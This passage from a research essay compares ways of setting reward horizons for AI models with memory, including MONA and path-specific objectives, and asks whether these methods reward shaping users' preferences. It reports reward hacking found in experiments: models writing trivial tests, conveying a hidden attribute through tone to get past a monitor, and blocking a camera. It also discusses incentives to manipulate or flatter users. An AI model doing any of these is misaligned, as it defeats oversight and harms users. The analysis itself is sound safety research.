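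Participants also reported more confidence and satisfaction over the sessions with memory, though they found memory less effective when the kind of work changed. They said restating a preference worked better than relying on the assistant's notes. The study took about an hour and a half per person, so it tests memory between sessions but not over weeks. Participants adopted preferences for the study, so the results don't show how much people want an assistant to act on what it knows about them.

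### Do people prefer answers that use their notes?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal memories and one without.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
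| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

In the numerical example, a note adds a point in every later session. For many real questions, though, a note may add nothing or make the answer worse, in which case a session cut does users little harm.

The study is less informative about resumed work because its participants left out questions that depended on an earlier conversation, where memory should help most. A person returning to a half-finished program needs the assistant to know what they tried last week, even if they don't want it to mention their job in an answer about pasta.

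Automatic judges chose the answers with memory much more often than people did, even though the judges could see the memories. Using an automatic judge's score to reward memory use in training could therefore teach an assistant to mention personal details more often than users like.

### Methods that look beyond one session

The reward for Mehri's reflections stops at the end of the session. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, use a much longer horizon. Their model reads a series of recorded conversations and decides which facts to store, update or delete. After the last session, another model answers questions using the stored facts, and each question belongs to the session that contains the evidence for it. The reward for session $t$ is

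$$r_t = \text{QA}(M_T, Q_t) - \lambda\, \text{Comp}(M_T)$$

$M_T$ is the memory after the final session, $Q_t$ is the set of questions about session $t$, and QA measures how closely the answers match the correct ones. Comp penalizes a memory longer than a set fraction of the conversations' length, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Training begins with up to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and 32, because early mistakes carry forward and make long runs hard to learn from. In the final stage, storing a fact in the first session can be rewarded 31 sessions later.

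A horizon this long can assign credit to the wrong session. Suppose the model stores a sister's nut allergy in session 3 and deletes it in session 20. It then fails the final question about the allergy, and session 3 loses reward even though the model stored the fact correctly in that session. Yan and colleagues therefore add a second reward. They rerun a single session several times from the same starting memory and test the result immediately, so this part of their training has a horizon of one session.

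Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use only rewards of this shorter kind in *MemBuilder*, arguing that one reward after dozens of sessions is too sparse to show which notes helped. Instead, a stronger model writes questions about each session and its links to earlier memories, and the model in training is rewarded according to how many can be answered from its updated memory. It earns less for storing too much and nothing for notes in an invalid format.

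A 4-billion-parameter model that first imitated expert examples and then trained this way scored 84.23% on LoCoMo, a test of memory over conversations of up to 35 sessions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower in the same set-up. This is good evidence that rewards from one session at a time can teach a model to keep records that work over dozens of sessions, although we can't tell how much of the result came from imitation.

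Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, do carry reward from later replies back to earlier notes. One part of their system decides whether to save a piece of information, and another decides which saved memory to use in a reply. A language model first estimates the information's value, which gives the decision to save it a provisional reward. If the system later uses the memory, the decision also earns a share of the score for that later reply:

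$$r_{\text{past}}^{\text{truth}} = r_{\text{past}}^{\text{proxy}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{future}}^{\text{qual}}$$

For instance, suppose a note that coffee makes the user's heart race gets a provisional reward of 0.4. Some sessions later, the note helps the assistant recommend tea, and a language model scores that reply at 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total reward for saving the note is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. If the assistant never uses the note, the reward stays at 0.4.

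The benefit of this delayed reward varied across the three sets of long conversations on which Ke and colleagues tested their system. They scored replies by how closely they resembled human text. Removing the delayed reward lowered the score from 80.33 to 76.19 on one set and from 59.81 to 58.78 on another. On the third set it made almost no difference (66.01 against 65.99), while stopping the system from adapting during the test lowered the score far more.

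### Could a changed user raise these rewards?

Yan and Shen both use recorded conversations, so the model cannot change the user. It earns reward by recalling what the user said. With live users, an assistant that also chose its replies to maximize this reward might steer people towards facts that are easy to store, but making them more satisfied would not increase its reward.

The delayed reward used by Ke and colleagues leaves more room for the system to influence users. A language model scores the reply, so a user's approval doesn't directly affect the reward, but the score could still rise if users' requests became easier to answer well. The system can influence users only by choosing what to remember and when to bring it up. Even this could matter, for example if it reminded a resentful user of every past quarrel with a sister.

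Two other methods base the reward on signals from the user. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) takes its reward from the user's next message. The reward rises with words such as "thanks" and falls with words such as "incorrect", and the system uses it to update a profile that lasts across sessions. On the MultiSessionCollab test, this system had similar task success to an assistant that only wrote reflections, and it required less effort from users.

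Here the training horizon is one turn, but the reward can still rise because the user has changed. Someone who has lowered their standards, or given up correcting the assistant, stops sending the messages that reduce the reward. The damage is limited because the profile affects only which stored preferences the assistant looks up, and the language model doesn't change.

ByteDance's opening questions are tied more directly to later visits. Zheng and colleagues reward each question based on a model's predictions of whether the user will click on it and how many sessions will follow. In a live test of more than a month, the click rate was 9.4% higher than with the existing system, and the number of days on which people used the product was 0.184% higher. The reward would also rise if users became more attached to the assistant, even if the questions were no more useful to them.

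| Method | What earns reward | Last event that counts | Could a changed user raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues | A full record of the preferences the user voiced | End of the session | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Correct answers from memory | Test after each session | No, with recorded conversations |
| Yan and colleagues | Correct answers from memory | Test after up to 32 sessions | No, with recorded conversations |
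| Ke and colleagues | A judge's score for a later reply | A later use of the memory | Indirectly |
| Hao and colleagues | Approval in the user's next message | Next turn | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Predicted clicks and later sessions | Later sessions | Yes |

The length of the horizon doesn't determine the answers in the last column. A reward for approval can favour influence over the user within one turn, while a reward for recall can span 32 sessions without favouring it. But rewarding recall can only teach an assistant to remember that a student struggles with fractions, not to spend this week on fractions so that next month's algebra goes better. To learn that from experience, the assistant must be rewarded for how the student does later.

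### Tasks that nobody can declare finished

A task-boundary limit could give this credit, but someone has to decide when the task ends. Suppose a man asks an assistant in January to help him lower his blood pressure, and he reaches his target in May. If the task ends in May, the assistant gets no credit for habits that last. If the task includes keeping his blood pressure down, it lasts for the rest of his life, and the task boundary no longer shortens the horizon.

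METR's rule for what counts as one task helps in some cases. It defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this rule, thirty separate vocabulary drills are thirty tasks, and the horizon can be cut after each one. Coaching is a single long task if each week's advice depends on what failed the week before. The rule therefore gives the longest horizon to coaching, where the assistant has many chances to change what a person wants and the person may have asked it to.

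Companionship is harder still, because it has no task to finish. A horizon that ends with the task would have to count all reward until the user leaves for good, and if developers treat leaving as a failure, the assistant gets more reward by making the user reluctant to leave. This matters in practice for memory research, since Ke and colleagues describe companionship as the goal of their system.

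Many users never say when a task is over, and an assistant that earns reward until they do could keep suggesting one more improvement. A program could decide instead, using labels like those in *ThoughtTrace* to check whether a new message continues the old task. But it might treat a companion chat that picks up yesterday's thread every evening as one endless task.

A developer could also set a fixed period, such as four weeks. In the numerical example, a user with one session a week would have four sessions, and shaping would only break even. A user with one session a day would have 28, and shaping would earn +24. The limit for open-ended goals should therefore be set in sessions, because a limit in weeks would protect heavy users least.

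Health and study tasks sometimes have a date that neither the developer nor the assistant can move, such as a check-up or an exam. The reward can then include a blood pressure reading or an exam mark, which doesn't improve just because the patient or student is content. A companion chatbot usually has no such date or measurement, so its developer must either end the horizon with each session or pick an arbitrary number of sessions.

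## Can an assistant be trained to plan past the cut without being paid for later influence?

Developers can reward groundwork for later sessions without rewarding whatever the user does in them. An overseer can forecast how useful today's work will be, and developers can train on that forecast instead of the outcome. Alternatively, they can count later ratings but leave out the part that comes from changes in the user's preferences. Forecasting fails when the overseer doesn't recognize that the assistant is influencing the user. Leaving out part of a rating requires knowing how the user would have rated the same help if their preferences hadn't changed.

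### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding up the rewards that follow a step, MONA credits the step with

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the work. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or another AI that applies written principles. Training works as follows:

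1. The assistant takes one step, such as writing a reply or a note.
2. The step earns its immediate reward, such as the user's rating.
3. The overseer judges how much the step will help later, without seeing what it led to.
4. The algorithm adds the two numbers and makes the step more or less likely. It ignores all later rewards.

An assistant trained this way can still plan, but it learns only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

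In the earlier numerical example, a five-session horizon rewarded both a note about the user (+3) and shaping (+1). Suppose MONA treats each session as one step and the overseer expects four more sessions. The overseer gives the note an approval of 4, so it still earns +3 after losing 1 point in the first session. If the overseer recognizes the shaping and gives it no approval, the shaping earns −3, which is its loss in the first session.

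Meta's method for suggesting business messages, described earlier, also trains one reply at a time on a forecast of later reward. But a model learns that forecast from what earlier customers did, so it forecasts more reward for replies that use any influence that worked on those customers. In MONA, by contrast, approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the assistant's actions. The training code for the two methods could look almost the same, so a developer would have to check where the forecast came from.

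### Three tests without users

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. Influencing a user in one session and getting better ratings in the next fits this description, but their tests involved no users.

In the coding test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With the same rewards, MONA produced a model that scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

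In the loan test, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned about the "extremely low disposable income" of an English teacher with identical figures. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without it.

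The remaining test was a small grid game in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so a program that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. In the data released with the original experiment, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. Training with MONA led to cheating 0.0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

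The approval in the grid game came from an exact calculation of the value of good behaviour, which nobody has for an assistant. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the program needed a longer horizon to do well, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

### Where the approval comes from

Cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to score the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because doing so changed the frozen copy's decisions.

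A developer could make the same mistake with an assistant by simulating the next five sessions and using the simulated user's ratings as the approval. If that user's preferences can change, the assistant again has an incentive to shape them. CollabLLM avoided this by giving its simulated users fixed goals.

The MONA paper lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves steps that would help them do it. In the last, the overseer watches the whole task and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls in between. Its traders might notice a hidden trick that will raise the reward and bet on it without telling the overseer that it is a trick.

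Human forecasts for every step would be expensive, so developers would probably train a model to supply them. Heath tested this in the grid game. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. The program also rarely accomplished anything, so it had few chances to cheat. With more training, it might have become more useful or learned to block the camera.

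### What MONA gives up

An assistant trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a brilliant move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. Similarly, a tutor that discovered an odd but effective order of topics would get no credit for next month's results unless the overseer could see in advance why it would work.

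In theory, the loss depends on how good the forecasts are. If the approval equals the true value of continuing optimally, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value of continuing as a particular expert would, MONA's policy does at least as well as that expert. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training, and in 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

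MONA has an advantage over shortening the horizon when people want help to change. Shortening the horizon doesn't separate encouraging Diana to exercise from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. An overseer who understands exercise and conspiracy theories can approve only the first.

### When the overseer approves influence

Under MONA, the assistant has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a step look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA does not solve flattery within a single reply.

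Alice asked her assistant to help her eat better. After a tense conversation, the assistant might write in its notes, "Alice gets anxious when reminded about her diet. Keep it light." An overseer could easily approve this note as considerate. In later sessions, the assistant reads the note and stops mentioning the diet, and Alice drifts back to fast food.

If the overseer mistakes shaping for help and gives it an approval of 4, the shaping earns −3 + 4 = +1, the same as with a five-session horizon. But this reward doesn't depend on how well the influence works on the user. Training with a long horizon could reinforce a strange remark because users happened to become more generous after it, whereas under MONA the remark earns approval only if the overseer thinks it will help.

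The choice of overseer therefore matters. If Alice supplies the approval herself, an assistant that has already changed her will be judged by the person she has become. Someone outside the conversation is harder to influence but knows less about what she wants. Heath thinks that MONA suits recommenders that might shift users' preferences, and that the main difficulty is defining an approval that captures what users really value.

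Developers can also combine MONA with a longer horizon by counting real rewards for the next few steps and adding an approval for what comes after:

$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j + r^A_{i+M+1}$$

For an assistant, $M$ could cover the rest of the session. Training would then use real ratings to reward questions and a forecast to reward notes. But the assistant would have the whole session to influence both the user and the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for a persuasive assistant might be much less than a session.

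### Leaving out the path through the user's preferences

In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues take a different approach, which counts later rewards but only those that reach the assistant by acceptable routes. A reply can raise later ratings in these ways:

- The reply improves a draft or a note, which makes later help better, which raises the ratings.
- The reply changes the user's preferences, which changes what they ask for and how they rate it.
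- The reply improves the draft, and the draft changes the user's preferences, which again affects the ratings.

A path-specific objective keeps only the improvement that doesn't pass through the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call such protected things "delicate": it is hard to write a reward for them, and deliberate influence over them can easily do harm. If $Z$ stands for the user's preferences and $\bar a$ for a default action, the objective for an action $a$ is

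$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a,\; Z = Z_{\bar a})$$

This is the total reward that would follow from $a$ if the user's preferences developed as they would have after the default action. In the numerical example, the note's later gains don't depend on changing the user, so its total over five sessions is still +3. Shaping loses its gains, so its total is −3. This holds even if shaping takes effect within a minute, so this objective can remove incentives that a session cut leaves in place.

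In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the robot plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. An assistant trained like this would similarly adapt to a change in a user's tastes, whether the change happened on its own or the assistant caused it by accident.

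### What a developer would need to know

To compute this objective, a developer has to decide which parts of the user to protect. Protecting beliefs would remove the reward for falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but also the reward for correcting a user's mistake. Protecting interests would deny a tutor credit for a pupil's new interest in chemistry, and protecting knowledge would deny it credit for what the pupil had learned. Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

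The developer must also estimate how the protected preferences would have developed under the default action. The 2022 paper suggests three ways to do this:

- Simulate the user under a policy that the developer trusts.
- Assume a rule for how preferences usually drift.
- Hold the preferences fixed at their current values.

In the simulated recommender described earlier, all three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But the simulation gave the researchers direct access to those preferences.

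For real users, the hardest part is finding out how someone would have rated the assistant's work if the work hadn't changed them. Suppose a bold draft on Monday leads to better ratings on Friday, partly because the text is good and partly because the user has come to like bold writing. Comparing users who received the draft with users who didn't measures the total effect. But no experiment can produce a user who worked with the draft all week and kept the tastes of someone who never saw it. Farquhar and colleagues show that beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't separate the two effects, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions about how people change.

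Even if calculated perfectly, a path-specific objective would still reward some harmful behavior, such as encouraging someone who already wants approval for gambling, as in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Scoring by preferences the assistant can't change

A simpler option is to let the user change but score the assistant by a standard that doesn't change with them. Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives of this kind, using the notation introduced earlier, in which $R_\theta$ is the rating given by a person in cognitive state $\theta$:

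| Standard | What training maximizes, on average |
|---|---|
| Initial preferences | $\sum_{t} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ |
| Preferences without the assistant ("natural shifts") | $\sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ |
| Current preferences, with no influence allowed | $\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, provided that $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$ |

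The initial standard scores a burger in June by Alice's preferences in January. Under natural shifts, the score allows for the chance that she would have given up her diet anyway. Suppose that chance is 30%, and that the burger is worth −10 to an Alice who kept her diet and +5 to one who didn't. The score is then 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5, so soothing her into ordering it still looks bad.

Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural shifts, but the calculations differ. The natural-shifts calculation scores what Alice does after she has changed, including the burgers she orders. The path-specific calculation also replaces her later requests with the ones she would have made if she hadn't changed.

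Rewarding an assistant according to a user's initial preferences can lock the user into them. If a therapy chatbot's user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot earns reward for encouraging those patterns, even if the user would soon have begun to question them. If a user is a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are recorded for training, the policy that earns the most reward keeps him one. Updating the record may not help, because someone who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

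A fixed standard can also reward influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he never pursues it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate every step at −10. Scoring by his initial preferences rewards the assistant for making him a poet and keeping him one. Scoring by natural shifts, meaning the preferences he would have had without the assistant, doesn't fix this, because he would have kept his ambition along with his old life.

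Forbidding all influence avoids Derek's misery but allows very little help. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy that satisfies the constraint and counts as optimal is to do nothing. They therefore propose a looser rule that permits influence if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied with the policy as with inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

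$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, as scored by the person in state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This would let an assistant teach a skill that the earlier and later selves both value. But for both Bob and Diana, only inaction passes, because the two versions of each person disagree about everything else the system could do.

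I think lock-in is a smaller problem when the standard is specific and the work is short. If a student agrees to an outline, it is reasonable to score the next five sessions against it. But scoring a year of health coaching by what someone wanted on the first day is much harder to defend.

### Asking a judge about long-term benefit

Developers could also train an assistant on a judge's view of what is good for the user in the long run. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did something related in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations in 12 areas, such as health and education, to train 15 traits, and paired each conversation with criteria for a good response. The traits include truthfulness, accepting human correction (which includes avoiding manipulation), and "option-preserving patience" (taking delayed effects into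 account).

The reward comes from applying these criteria to the model's response in that conversation. The conversations are synthetic, so no real user's well-being could be measured a month later. The paper is partly motivated by long-term well-being, but the reward covers only how well the response deals with foreseeable consequences. The reward is therefore similar to MONA's approval, with the criteria written in advance.

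These conversations made up 5% of the training mix. Compared with a model trained on the standard mix with the same amount of computation, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. On a test of how models handle unhealthy emotional reliance, it scored 1.000 against 0.825. It also refused 40% of the time on that test, against 7% for the other model. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, since the new model scored higher even on the cases where neither model refused (1.000 against 0.874).

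The reward criteria mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, scores didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, including the one on emotional reliance. This is encouraging for developers who want to discourage influence that earns reward within a single reply, which no choice of cut can do. But the evaluations scored only the model's responses, so they can't show whether users would become less dependent on the new model.

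A developer could go further and ask real users after three months whether the assistant had been good for them. The score would then depend on an outcome instead of a forecast, and an assistant could raise it by changing how users judge their own lives. Measures such as blood pressure avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people want from an assistant.

### The designs compared

| Design | Help it can reward | Influence incentive that remains | What it requires |
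|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cut | Replies that are useful at once | Flattery or false claims that raise the rating of a single reply | A reward that contains no information from later turns |
| Session cut | Questions and plans that help before the user leaves | Any influence that raises reward within the session | A return that stops when the session ends, and a reward with no later information |
| Task cut | Groundwork for later sessions of the same task | Shaping that raises reward before a long task ends | A clear end to the task that the assistant can't postpone |
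| MONA | Groundwork whose value an overseer can foresee, including notes for future tasks | Influence within one step, and influence that the overseer mistakes for help | An overseer who can judge each step, and forecasts that don't depend on outcomes |
| Path-specific objective | Later help that doesn't work by changing protected preferences | Exploiting preferences the user already has, and influencing anything left unprotected | A causal model of the user, a default action, and a choice of what to protect |
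| Fixed-standard scoring | Later help that the initial or uninfluenced user would value | Keeping the user's old preferences in place, or changing the user to satisfy them | A record of initial preferences, or an estimate of how they would have developed without the assistant |
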